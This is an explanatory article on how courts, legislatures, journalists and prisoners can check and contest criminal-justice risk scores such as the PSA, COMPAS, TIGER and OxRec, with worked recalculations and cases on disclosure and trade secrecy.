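# How Courts, Ministers and the Public Can Check and Challenge Algorithmic Risk Scores

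## What a risk score is and what can be challenged in it

A risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a person is to do something, calculated from recorded facts about them. Courts, prisons, parole boards and probation services use these scores to estimate whether someone will commit another offence, miss a court date or break prison rules. Brenner, Gersen and colleagues (2020), in *Constitutional Dimensions of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, counted more than twenty American states that calculate the risk of reoffending this way.

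Contesting a score means examining it or the tool that produced it, objecting on stated grounds, and getting an answer from someone who can change the outcome. The person scored is the obvious challenger, but prosecutors, victims' families, journalists and researchers also contest scores. How much they can achieve depends a good deal on how the tool's makers built it.

### From past cases to a category

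Developers start with records of people whom courts or prisons released, and of what those people did afterwards. They look for facts known at the time of release, such as youth or a long list of convictions, that were more common among those who reoffended. These facts become the tool's inputs. Each input gets a weight, a number that sets how much it raises or lowers the score. The weighted inputs add up to a total, and cut-offs divide the possible totals into categories such as low, moderate and high. A judge or parole board member may see only the category.

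Many American courts consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before deciding on bail. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the organisation that helps courts to run the tool. The PSA uses nine inputs covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court attendance to make three separate predictions. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists four inputs that count towards missing a court date, seven towards a new arrest and five towards a new violent arrest. The points for court attendance and for new arrests each convert to a scale from 1 to 6, and the points for violence convert to a flag that is either present or absent. A missed hearing from more than two years ago raises only the court attendance score, so a challenger has to know which prediction the official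 relied on.

The PSA is a points card, a formula that adds whole-number points for each answer and converts the total into an estimate of risk. The example here uses a smaller, invented card that predicts reoffending within two years of release, and applies it to Martin, a fictional 31-year-old prisoner.

| Item | Points | Martin's entry | Martin's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at release | under 25: 2; 25 to 39: 1; 40 or over: 0 | 31 | 1 |
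| Previous convictions | none: 0; one or two: 1; three or more: 3 | two | 1 |
| Broke the terms of earlier supervision | yes: 2; no: 0 | yes | 2 |
| In work when arrested | yes: 0; no: 1 | no | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 |

A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 or 5 moderate, and 6 to 8 high. Martin is rated moderate. If the breach of supervision belongs to another man with the same name, Martin's total falls to 3 and his category to low. If the clerk instead got the employment line wrong, the corrected total is 4 and Martin is still moderate. Anyone with the card can work this out in a minute, before deciding whether an objection is worth making.

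Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner does not disclose how it weights each answer. A staff member filling in his assessment ticked "yes" on one question where the answer was "no". Without the weights, as Rebecca Wexler explains in *Code of Silence*, he could not tell whether the error was decisive or trivial. Rodríguez got round this by comparing his results with those of prisoners whose other answers all matched his, which few people are in a position to do. According to the AI Incident Database, he went back before the parole board with the same faulty score.

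A regression formula replaces whole points with weights that a statistical procedure estimates from past cases, often to several decimal places, and it turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here each x is an input, each b after the first is that input's weight, b₀ is a constant, and e is about 2.718. Suppose Martin's sum inside the inner brackets is −0.4, including 0.8 from the false breach. His probability is then 40 percent. Without the breach, the sum would be −1.2 and the probability 23 percent. For a prisoner whose sum is 2.0, removing the same entry lowers the probability from 88 to 77 percent. The effect of a wrong entry on the probability therefore depends on all the other answers, whereas on a points card it changes everybody's score by the same number of points. A person with a calculator can still do the calculation.

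Real tools such as OxRec, which the Dutch probation service uses, work this way. Researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) helped to build a prison tool named TIGER. The university reports that they checked a newer set of formulas, with separate versions for men and women, by ten-fold cross-validation. This means fitting the weights on nine tenths of the cases, testing them on the remaining tenth, and repeating until each tenth has been the test set once.

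### Where officials use scores, and how far they must follow them

Brenner and colleagues found that risk scores are used in most types of decisions about someone's liberty in the American criminal justice system. Judges see them when setting bail and, in at least ten states, when sentencing. Parole boards and probation officers use them to decide on release and the terms of supervision. Prison services also use them to choose a person's security level or identify who needs drug treatment.

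The score is usually advice. Each locality that uses the PSA writes a table, the Release Conditions Matrix, that matches scores to conditions of release, since the PSA itself makes no recommendation. Judges may depart from the table, but New Jersey requires them to justify doing so. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* recommends a similar rule everywhere because unusual facts can always bear on one person's risk, though it concedes that overruling a tool may make decisions less accurate and less consistent.

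Some laws give officials less discretion over how to use a score. Under the U.S. Code's *Release of a prisoner* section, a federal prisoner who has earned enough time credits can move early to home confinement or a halfway house if they were rated minimum or low risk in their last two assessments. A prisoner with a higher rating needs the warden's approval, and the warden must first find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good faith effort to lower their risk, and is unlikely to reoffend. The ratings come from a tool called PATTERN, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step Act Earned Time Credits*.

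Louisiana has no such exception. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* lists a low-risk designation from a validated instrument among its conditions for parole, along with others such as a hundred hours of pre-release programmes. The instrument is TIGER, and since August 2024 prisoners rated moderate or high risk cannot put a case to the parole board. ProPublica, reporting with Verite News, found about 13,000 people with such ratings, nearly half the state's prisoners, though not all of them would otherwise have qualified for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses scores to exclude prisoners automatically. ProPublica later counted 714 parole hearings in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 1,785 in the two years before. The score cannot explain the whole fall, because the same law lengthened the clean disciplinary record that prisoners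 need, and the board's director says an earlier reform had already released many prisoners with easier cases.

### Contesting a score and improving it

A person with a bad score can contest it by arguing that it is wrong, as when a loan applicant shows that debts attributed to her were never hers. The person can instead accept the score and change their circumstances to get a better one, as when an applicant pays off other debts and applies again. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls this second option recourse and observes that researchers have studied it far more than contesting.

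The federal system is designed partly to allow recourse. It reassesses prisoners periodically, and the law counts a fall in risk in their favour. TIGER offers little recourse, because most of its inputs, such as age at first arrest, work history and past parole revocations, are facts about a prisoner's past, and none of them records what he has done in prison. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment when officials cancelled his hearing because of his moderate risk rating. He said they told him that nothing he did could change it. Someone in his position can only try to show that the rating is mistaken or that the state should not use it this way.

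Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a decision can be mistaken. It may fail to match the truth about a person, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. Or it may fail to match what the available facts support, given the level of risk the decision-maker has chosen to accept, as when a bank refuses an applicant whose true probability of repaying meets its cut-off. Nobody can know at a hearing what a prisoner would do if released, and if he stays in prison nobody will ever find out. Most challenges to risk scores therefore have to allege the second kind of mistake, arguing from the facts and the formula.

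The tool also leaves out relevant evidence. In 2021, when the Louisiana board could still hear such cases, Alonzo Allen came before it with the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar record. A board member asked him whether the score might be wrong. Allen thought it was, his warden described his years of effort to overcome addiction, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. The board had weighed facts that the formula does not include, which the 2024 law no longer lets it do in such cases. When ProPublica spoke to Allen, he had kept to his parole terms for nearly four years. That does not prove the score wrong, because a moderate rating can be accurate even if most people who receive it never reoffend.

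### The four targets

A challenger can attack the facts entered, the calculation, the formula's validity, or the use that officials make of the score.

The simplest ground for challenging a score is a factual error, which can raise or lower it. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge released Lamonte Mims, who faced firearms charges, after seeing a PSA result on which the question about earlier sentences of imprisonment was answered "no". Mims had served three months for violating probation. Five days after his release, according to the charges, he took part in a killing. *Letter offers window into mistaken release of San Francisco Twin Peaks murder* (Lee, 2017) made public a letter in which the city's pretrial service admitted the error to the courts. ABC7 News reported that the service's staff would not have recommended release if the question had been answered correctly. The judge, the prosecutor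 and the defence lawyer had all had the scores, but nobody caught the mistake on the nine-question form.

A risk score can be miscalculated even when every entry is correct. A clerk may add the numbers incorrectly. More seriously, the software may contain an implementation error, where the installed formula differs from the published one, such as a weight with the wrong sign or a cut-off in the wrong place. Such an error affects everyone the software scores, and only someone who has both the published formula and the installed software's results can detect it.

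Someone who challenges a score's validity accepts the entries and the arithmetic but disputes whether the formula predicts what officials think it predicts. Validation tests this by comparing predictions with what people later did, ideally where the tool is in use. The usual measures are AUC, calibration and error rates by group. APPR reports that researchers checked the PSA on more than 500,000 further cases and that it predicts well across racial and ethnic groups, but APPR also promotes the tool, so independent tests carry more weight. It also matters which outcome the tool predicts. Brookings says the PSA predicts convictions, while APPR's own pages say arrests, and many arrests never lead to a conviction.

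After the San Francisco killing, a critic objected in KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* that the PSA gives three violent offences the same points as ten. The points are supposed to reflect how strongly a fact predicts an outcome, not how much blame a person deserves, so the objection succeeds only if people with ten violent convictions are arrested noticeably more often than people with three. Someone can check this because the points are public.

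Finally, people can challenge how a score is used. A score may be accurate and still be the wrong basis for a decision. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that its purpose was to direct counselling and job training to the prisoners most likely to return. The legislature turned it into a bar on parole without changing the formula. The choice of cut-off can also be challenged. Data can show that 40 in 100 people with a given score reoffend, but whether that is too many to allow a hearing is a judgement about acceptable risk. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such disputes aside and hold decision-makers to standards those decision-makers have already adopted. That limit is sensible for a bank, but a parole rule is public law, so citizens can reasonably contest the standard itself.

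### Who can act on a challenge

The simplest remedy is for the officer who filled in the form to correct it. When that fails, or when the problem is in the tool itself, people can take their challenge to the courts, to ministers and parliaments, or to the public.

A court can order an agency to disclose a formula, set aside a decision and send it back, or rule that a use of scores is unlawful. A court can do the most for the person in the case, but it decides only what the parties properly bring before it. Brenner and colleagues describe two appeals in 2018 in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined, for procedural reasons, to decide whether using risk tools at sentencing was fair to the defendants.

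A minister who runs the prisons can usually suspend a tool, commission an audit or have staff rescore everyone affected, without anyone first having to prove they were personally harmed. Legislatures can change the rule that gives a score its effect, as Louisiana's did. They can also decide in advance whether outsiders will see the formula. For example, the U.S. Code's *Development of risk and needs assessment system* section requires the Attorney General to publish the federal risk system on the Justice Department's website. Neither ministers nor legislatures normally reopen an individual prisoner's case.

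The public has no power to issue orders, but reporters, academics and campaigners can compare thousands of cases where a court sees one, and they can make a tool harder to defend. In Louisiana, ProPublica published the parole board's count of hearings cancelled because of a prisoner's score, which was at least 70 in the first four and a half months.

### Secrecy and complexity

All of this depends on somebody being able to see how the score was produced. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to. A company or a state may deliberately conceal it. Most people lack the training to read code and statistics. And a machine-learning model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that its working does not correspond to any reasoning a person could follow, even with training.

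Opacity in this sense comes from secrecy when the owner withholds the formula, the code or the data, and from complexity when it remains after full disclosure. COMPAS is a plain case of secrecy. Its longer version takes 137 inputs, and anyone can read the questions, which range from previous drug arrests to neighbourhood crime, but the company withholds how the answers are combined. A simple points card would be just as secret if its owner withheld it, and a court could fix that quickly by ordering disclosure. The lack of training that Burrell describes also has a remedy, since a defendant's lawyer can hire a statistician to work through a regression formula. Neither remedy helps much with a model made of thousands of decision trees. Even if the owner discloses all of the code and the statistician reruns it and confirms the score, the statistician may still be unable to tell the defendant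 why he received it.

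## Finding out that a score was used and obtaining the formula

To check a score, a challenger needs information held by the agency that used it or the company that built the tool. The challenger first has to find out whether officials used a tool at all, and then needs its name and version, the answers staff entered, the weights and cut-offs, the evidence that it predicts well, and the code and data behind it. Agencies often answer some requests for this information and refuse others.

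| What the challenger learns | What this allows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Officials used a score | Asking for the rest; arguing that the law does not permit scores in such decisions | How the score came about |
| The tool's name and version | Finding studies of the tool and other people's challenges to it | Whether staff filled it in correctly |
| The answers entered | Correcting factual errors | Whether a correction would change the category |
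| The weights and cut-offs | Recalculating the score; seeing which facts count against a person | Whether the formula predicts well |
| Validation results | Arguing that the tool predicts poorly, or worse for some groups | Whatever the study did not measure |
| The code and the data | Finding implementation errors; running new tests | How far the official relied on the score |

*Layered Opacity*, Winters's survey of American police and court technology, describes people who do not know that an automated system contributed to a decision about them, and others who know such systems exist but not whether officials used one in their case. Often the public learns of such a system only through a news story, a campaign group's records request, or the first person with the money and stamina to challenge it.

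A copy of the completed assessment is useful because it lets a person check the answers, and in *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on the defendant's chance to do so. But the person also needs to know how many points each answer added. Without the points, Martin, the fictional prisoner, could not have known that the breach of supervision was worth disputing and the employment entry was not.

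Even the full formula may not match what the software does. Winters quotes emails between Nebraska's prison department and the developer of its STRONG-R risk assessment. The software counted an earlier conviction for first-degree arson under a question about assaults. It also had no entries for breaches of city ordinances, so staff chose the state offence that seemed closest. In several cases they recorded disorderly conduct as official misconduct, which is an offence by public officials. A prisoner who answered the published questions from an accurate criminal record could get a different total from the software's, and would need to see how it classified offences to find out why.

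*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that reformers have focused too much on explaining decisions and too little on giving people evidence. Someone told that her risk score was 0.73 has been given a reason, but she cannot verify the number or see how a different answer would have changed it. Stewart sorted 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions by how much evidence the challengers obtained. In the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11.

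That gap probably exaggerates the effect of access, as Stewart acknowledges, because stronger cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding adds to the exaggeration because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is already a sign of a good case. One researcher also did all the coding. The figures are still consistent with the simpler point that challengers have little to argue when they have nothing to examine.

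### Registers and information requests

Some governments publish lists of their algorithms so that people do not have to ask. The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register. The United Kingdom publishes records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, its data and the role of staff in the decision. These records help with the top two rows of the table, but they contain nothing about any one person's score and seldom include the weights. They also depend on agencies filling them in, and the Dutch probation service registered OxRec late.

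Freedom-of-information requests can reveal more because they ask for documents, such as scoring manuals, contracts and validation reports. Anyone can make one, including journalists and researchers who have never been scored. However, authorities can withhold information that falls under an exemption. Britain's Freedom of Information Act protects personal data and commercial interests, but an authority using the commercial exemption must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. The American federal act exempts trade secrets and officials' internal deliberations. Winters reports that in 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use by ending a decades-old requirement to show that disclosure would cause competitive harm.

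Winters puts much of the blame on purchasing. An agency that signs a contract with restrictive terms gives up information that is hard to recover later, and some agencies do not know how their own tools work. The time to insist on openness is before the purchase, when the vendor still wants the sale. A bill proposed in Washington state in 2020 would have required agencies planning to buy or build an automated decision system to first publish a report on its inputs, purpose and likely effects, and take public comments for at least thirty days.

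### Access rights in European data protection law

A person who wants their own assessment has to use a different law, because information laws generally don't give strangers access to personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the data held about them. If a decision with serious effects is fully automated, they also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two EU Court of Justice rulings on credit scores settled much of what that phrase means.

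In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision about her, not SCHUFA. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the lender could not have explained the score, because it did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

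*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court said that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

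Under such a rule, Martin could learn that he would have been rated low without the breach of supervision, which is what he most needs to know to contest his score. But he might not get the points card, in which case he would have to trust the owner's account of it.

The rulings also do not directly cover most criminal justice scores. When police, prisons or probation services process data for criminal justice purposes, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR, and its right of access does not include the logic of a decision. Even if courts applied the rulings by analogy, the outcome would depend largely on how officials used the score. A rule like Louisiana's, which denies a parole hearing because of a rating, plainly draws strongly on the score, but a probation report that includes it as one item among many may not.

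### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Rodríguez had to work out for himself what effect a different answer would have. In July 2016 the New York parole board refused to release him, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct", although he had not had a disciplinary infraction for ten years. The problem was question 19, which asked the evaluator whether Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". COMPAS already included the prison's official disciplinary record as a separate input, so question 19 added a staff member's opinion to it.

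After 26 years in prison, Rodríguez knew other prisoners well enough to compare results with them. According to *Code of Silence*, one man's answer to question 19 was changed from "yes" to "no" at a reassessment, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez also found that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no". These comparisons were good evidence that the answer mattered a great deal, although a handful of forms could not establish its exact weight, and the same change might have moved Rodríguez's own score by a different amount.

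He then complained to a supervisor, as people in his position are supposed to do. In September the coordinator replied in writing that the answer should be changed and that the original assessment should not go to the board, but nobody produced a new assessment. He wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, but the score was the same when the board saw him again in January 2017. He told the commissioners that it did not represent who he was, and they granted him parole.

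Secrecy explains why Rodríguez needed months and other people's paperwork to show that the error was serious, but it does not explain the delay that followed, after the staff had agreed with him. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems and groups the institutions' responses into six kinds. One is avoiding scrutiny through opacity, and another is making strategic concessions or delaying. Rodríguez met something like both, although nothing in his account shows that the delay was deliberate. A right to see the formula would have helped him most if it had come with a deadline for correcting the score.

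### Why vendors want secrecy, and the replies

Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, treats its weights and prediction models as trade secrets. The usual justification for protecting such secrets is that companies will not invest in new tools if rivals can copy them. A patent bars others from using an invention for a fixed term, but a trade secret is protected only while it stays secret, so its owner has reason to fear any disclosure. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA-matching program TrueAllele, has told courts across the United States that showing his source code to defendants would allow others to reverse-engineer it.

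This argument has succeeded even in a death penalty case. In 2016 Michael Robinson, a defendant in Pennsylvania, asked for the TrueAllele code because the program had matched his DNA to a bandanna found near the scene of two murders. The judge refused, partly because Perlin might decline to testify for the prosecution if she ordered disclosure. A jury later acquitted Robinson of all charges, though his lawyers never saw the code.

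Some competitors operate with less secrecy. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defendants inspect its code under a protective order, a court order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it. Its developer told Rebecca Wexler, the lawyer who wrote *Code of Silence*, that the business depends on training and support rather than the code. HunchLab, which sold crime-forecasting software, used open-source code and shared its models and data with independent researchers.

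These examples do not prove that Northpointe could do the same without loss. A regression formula is a short list of numbers, and a rival could copy it far more easily than a large program. But a state could also fit a similar formula to its own records, which weakens the case for protecting Northpointe's. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that publicly available formulas predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does. If she is right, the secrecy prevents a good deal of public scrutiny without making the predictions more accurate.

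Secrecy can also stop people from gaming a system. Wexler accepts that argument for tax audits and airport screening, where someone who knew the rules could avoid detection. The argument is much weaker for risk scores built mainly on age and past convictions, which people cannot change. It applies somewhat to COMPAS, which includes people's answers about themselves, but an agency could check those answers against other records.

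A less respectable motive for secrecy is to keep defence lawyers from finding faults. New York City's chief medical examiner claimed trade secret protection for forensic software that the office had built with public money, although it had no commercial interests to protect. When a federal judge ordered the city to show the code to one defendant in 2016, his experts promptly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. Rudin and colleagues stress in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that typing mistakes and missing records are common wherever staff enter data by hand. They concede that open tools suffer from such errors too. But openness gives people outside the agency a chance to find them.

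Wexler proposes that criminal courts use protective orders, as civil courts already do in business disputes. A federal judge in Delaware once ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its formula under such an order. The company conceded some of the disputed facts rather than comply, which suggests that some owners have little trust in these orders. At present, defendants who seek privileged evidence also often have to convince a judge that it could be necessary to their case before they have seen it.

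### Expert access in *Flores v. Stanford*

COMPAS came under a protective order in a civil case that New York prisoners brought against the state's parole commissioners in 2018. The prisoners were serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as children. They argued, among other things, that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against people, although the Constitution entitles juvenile offenders to a real chance of release based on maturity and rehabilitation. One of the prisoners, L'Mani Delima, had been convicted at 13. At 26 he had a high score for violent felony risk and had been refused parole three times.

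Northpointe's early disclosures confirmed that age was an input but did not reveal how it affected the score. In February 2021 the court ordered the company to produce the regression models for the general and violent reoffending scales. It also had to produce its norm data, offender records from several jurisdictions that Northpointe uses to build the models and to turn raw scores into what the board sees. Only eight named lawyers could look at the material. They could not understand it, and Northpointe refused to let them show it to Rudin, their chosen expert.

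Northpointe objected that giving Rudin access would threaten its "very existence". She had tried unsuccessfully to work out what was inside COMPAS and had said publicly that Northpointe should be put out of business. In September 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the objection in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). It weighed the prisoners' need for this expert against the risk that secrets would reach a competitor. The judge accepted that the lawyers' access was useless without an expert. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had no say in what any competitor sold. She had promised under oath to keep the material confidential, and specific numerical values are hard to disclose by accident. The judge found her comments about Northpointe troubling but said they were not evidence that she would break a court order.

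Under the order's strict conditions, Rudin would receive the material on paper, could not copy, scan or "manipulate" it, could not use it in her other work, and had to destroy her notes when the case ended. An expert can read a printed formula and see whether youth raises the score, which was the prisoners' main question. Testing a large set of records on paper is much harder, since a statistician would normally load them into software. The order therefore gave much better access to the weights than to the evidence for them.

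It had taken three and a half years to get that far, and the public learned nothing about the formula, so the next prisoner who wants to know how COMPAS treats his age may have to start from the beginning to get the same material. Fordham Law News reported in *Times Union* (2023) that the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the lack of transparency around the parole board's version of COMPAS. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case page records that a judge declined to certify the lawsuit as a class action in February 2023, leaving the prisoners free to ask again, and that the two sides were in mediation that May. It still lists the case as ongoing.

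### Idaho's open pretrial tools

The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Statutes* require the records used to build or validate a pretrial risk assessment to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a score, or an expert witness has relied on one, the defendant may review all the calculations and data behind it. No builder or user may claim a trade secret to keep the tool's records out of a criminal or civil case. The law took effect on 1 July 2019, and EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes it as the first US state law of its kind. It covers nearly every row of the table and lets researchers test a tool before it harms anyone.

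The law's main limit is that it covers only tools used before trial. Winters describes another tool, the LSI-R, which Idaho's corrections department uses. Staff have an hour to get through its 54 yes-or-no questions, some of them about matters as subjective as a person's attitude towards authority. The law does not help a prisoner who disputes an LSI-R result at a later stage.

The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho 2019 H0118 Introduced* (2019), the first version of the bill, would have required public bodies to validate a tool as free of bias before using it and to post the report online. The transparency duties that became law do not include these requirements. Outsiders in Idaho can examine the evidence, but they have to find the time, money and skill to do it themselves. Still, a defendant's expert there can begin work without first spending years in court over access.

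### Partial disclosure in England and Wales

Probation offices in England and Wales began using the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) in 1996. It uses facts such as a person's criminal history to estimate their chance of reoffending, measured as a new conviction within two years. The formula is public, so someone who knows their own record can recalculate the score and see how a mistaken conviction affected it. However, there was also data that outsiders could not obtain.

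OGRS is also part of a much larger system, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prisons and probation services have used since 2001. Two of its twelve sections cover criminal history and the current offence. The other ten cover matters such as housing, work, drug use and attitudes, and officers score many of these at their own discretion. OASys contains further formulas for different kinds of reoffending, so one person may be rated high for any offence, medium for violence and low for sexual offences. Recalculating OGRS tests only one part of OASys. It cannot show whether an officer was right to call someone's housing unsuitable, or how that judgement affected the other ratings.

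The Conversation reported in 2023 that no scientist outside government had been allowed to analyse the data behind OASys in more than two decades. The Ministry of Justice said that an external evaluation would require access to personal data, including race, ethnicity and gender. The privacy concern is real, but researchers need those data to find out whether the tool treats groups differently. Withholding them also shields the ministry from an independent test for discrimination. *Flores* suggests that a flat refusal is not the only option. The norm data in that case were also offender records, and the judge let an outside expert see them under strict conditions.

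The analysis in The Conversation also lacked a dataset linking OASys predictions to the decisions they were meant to inform, and courts had no specific guidance on turning the ratings into sentences. An outsider could therefore recalculate a person's OGRS score exactly and still be unable to tell whether it had lengthened that person's time in prison.

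## Recalculating the score: the Dutch OxRec case

A challenger can recalculate a score by applying the published formula to the answers staff entered and comparing the result with the official score. If the two match, the software applied the formula correctly to that person's answers, and the challenger can turn to whether the answers are true and whether the formula predicts well. If they differ, there is a mistake somewhere, possibly in the challenger's own calculation.

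A regression formula takes longer to calculate than Martin's points card and offers more chances to go wrong, so it helps to work in order:

1. Find out which version of the tool staff used on the date of the assessment, since agencies update formulas and repair software.
2. Check each answer against the person's record, using the agency's own definition of the question. "Employed" may or may not include unpaid work.
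3. Look up the weight for each answer, with all its published decimals, and add the weights together.
4. Put the total into the published equation to get a probability, and read the category from the cut-offs.
5. Compare the probability with the official one before comparing the categories.

A challenger who compares only the risk categories can miss an error, because a correct risk of 37 percent and a reported risk of 35 percent may both count as medium. If the probabilities differ, the challenger can change one part of the calculation at a time, such as a single weight, until the result matches the official figure. A change that reproduces the figure to the decimal is good evidence of what went wrong, and better evidence if it also reproduces other people's scores.

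From 2018, anyone in the Netherlands with a completed OxRec assessment could in principle have recalculated the score, because the tool's formula was public. The software used by the country's three probation organisations had calculated scores wrongly from the start. Government inspectors found the errors only when they read the code in 2025.

### The published formula

OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates how likely a person is to commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one year and within two years. Seena Fazel, a psychiatrist at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues built it from the records of prisoners released in Sweden between 2001 and 2009. They fitted the tool's weights on 37,100 of these prisoners and tested it on another 10,226 from different areas (Fazel, Chang and colleagues, 2016, *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*).

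The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics: sex, age, time spent in prison, whether the current offence was violent, any earlier violent conviction, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. After an officer answers the questions, the software writes the percentages and a category into the report that goes to the prosecutor or the court. For general reoffending, meaning any new offence, a risk below 30 percent is low, 30 to 50 percent is medium and above 50 percent is high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 percent.

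A challenger needs two papers to recalculate the result. The weights are in an appendix to the Swedish study. The equations for Dutch use are in a later study by Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, which tested OxRec on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 people on probation who had not been in prison. The equations have this form:

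risk = 1 − S^(e^(m × (total − 0.0392)))

Here "total" is the sum of the person's weights for general reoffending, and e is about 2.718. S is the share of people who would not reoffend during the period if the inner bracket were zero. A higher total makes the exponent larger, which makes the result smaller because S is less than 1. Fewer people are then expected not to reoffend, so the risk is higher. Statisticians call this a proportional-hazards model because each characteristic multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by the same factor throughout the period. The equation used earlier for Martin is different, so putting OxRec's weights into it would give a wrong answer.

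The number m stretches or shrinks the effect of all the weights together. It and S depend on the group to which the person belongs:

| Equation for general reoffending within two years | S | m | Risk if the bracket is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, original version | 0.2857 | 1 | 71.4% |
| Netherlands, released prisoners | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| Netherlands, non-prisoners | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |

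The Dutch version leaves out a question about migration and uses the number 0.0392 in its place. The Swedish version doesn't include this number. With the same bracket, a person is high risk under the Dutch equation for prisoners and medium risk under the one for non-prisoners, so using the wrong row can change a person's risk category.

Most of the 13 answers are facts a client could give a lawyer in one conversation. The neighbourhood score is harder to reproduce because it combines several statistics for a postcode area, but the probation organisations have said it changes the result by only 0 to 2 percent on average. A lawyer who left it out could still have spotted a large error.

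### Three errors in the software

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security investigated the probation organisations' algorithms from January to October 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms", 2026), describes how inspectors read the source code and design documents, interviewed IT staff and compared the installed formulas with the published ones. The software's version history showed that three errors had been there since OxRec came into use in 2018.

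- The software used the non-prisoners' equation for prisoners, and the prisoners' equation for everyone else.
- It classed people who had been in prison for less than six months as non-prisoners.
- When predicting general reoffending, it gave a drug problem a weight of 0.512. The published weight is 0.571.

Swapping the equations could change a score substantially. In the 2019 study, 28 percent of the non-prisoners reoffended within two years. If a non-prisoner's correct risk was also 28 percent, putting the same total into the prisoners' equation gives 35 percent, which changes the category from low to medium. Among released prisoners, the reoffending rate was 44 percent. If a prisoner's correct risk was 44 percent, the non-prisoners' equation also gives about 35 percent. The swap could thus give two people nearly the same score when their correct risks were 16 points apart.

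Under the six-month rule, the software classed a man who had served four months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, it then gave him the prisoners' equation, which was the right one. The two errors cancelled out for anyone released after less than six months, a group that made up 76 percent of the released prisoners in the 2019 study.

It also means that a programmer who corrected only the swap would have given all of them the wrong equation. In a February 2026 letter, the Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that the probation organisations had repaired the swap in autumn 2025 (Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The letter mentions other adjustments but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether the six-month rule was also corrected. The organisations have paused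 OxRec and promised to check the whole installation before using it again.

A fictional prisoner, Pieter, illustrates how the drug weight works. He has served four months, so the software happens to use the right equation for him. His weights add up to −0.695 before his drug problem is counted.

| Step | No drug problem | Published weight (0.571) | Installed weight (0.512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the weights | −0.695 | −0.124 | −0.183 |
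| Subtract 0.0392 | −0.734 | −0.163 | −0.222 |
| Multiply by 0.8604 | −0.632 | −0.140 | −0.191 |
| Raise e to that power | 0.532 | 0.869 | 0.826 |
| Raise 0.4450 to that power | 0.650 | 0.495 | 0.512 |
| Subtract from 1 to get the risk | 35.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Category | Medium | High | Medium |

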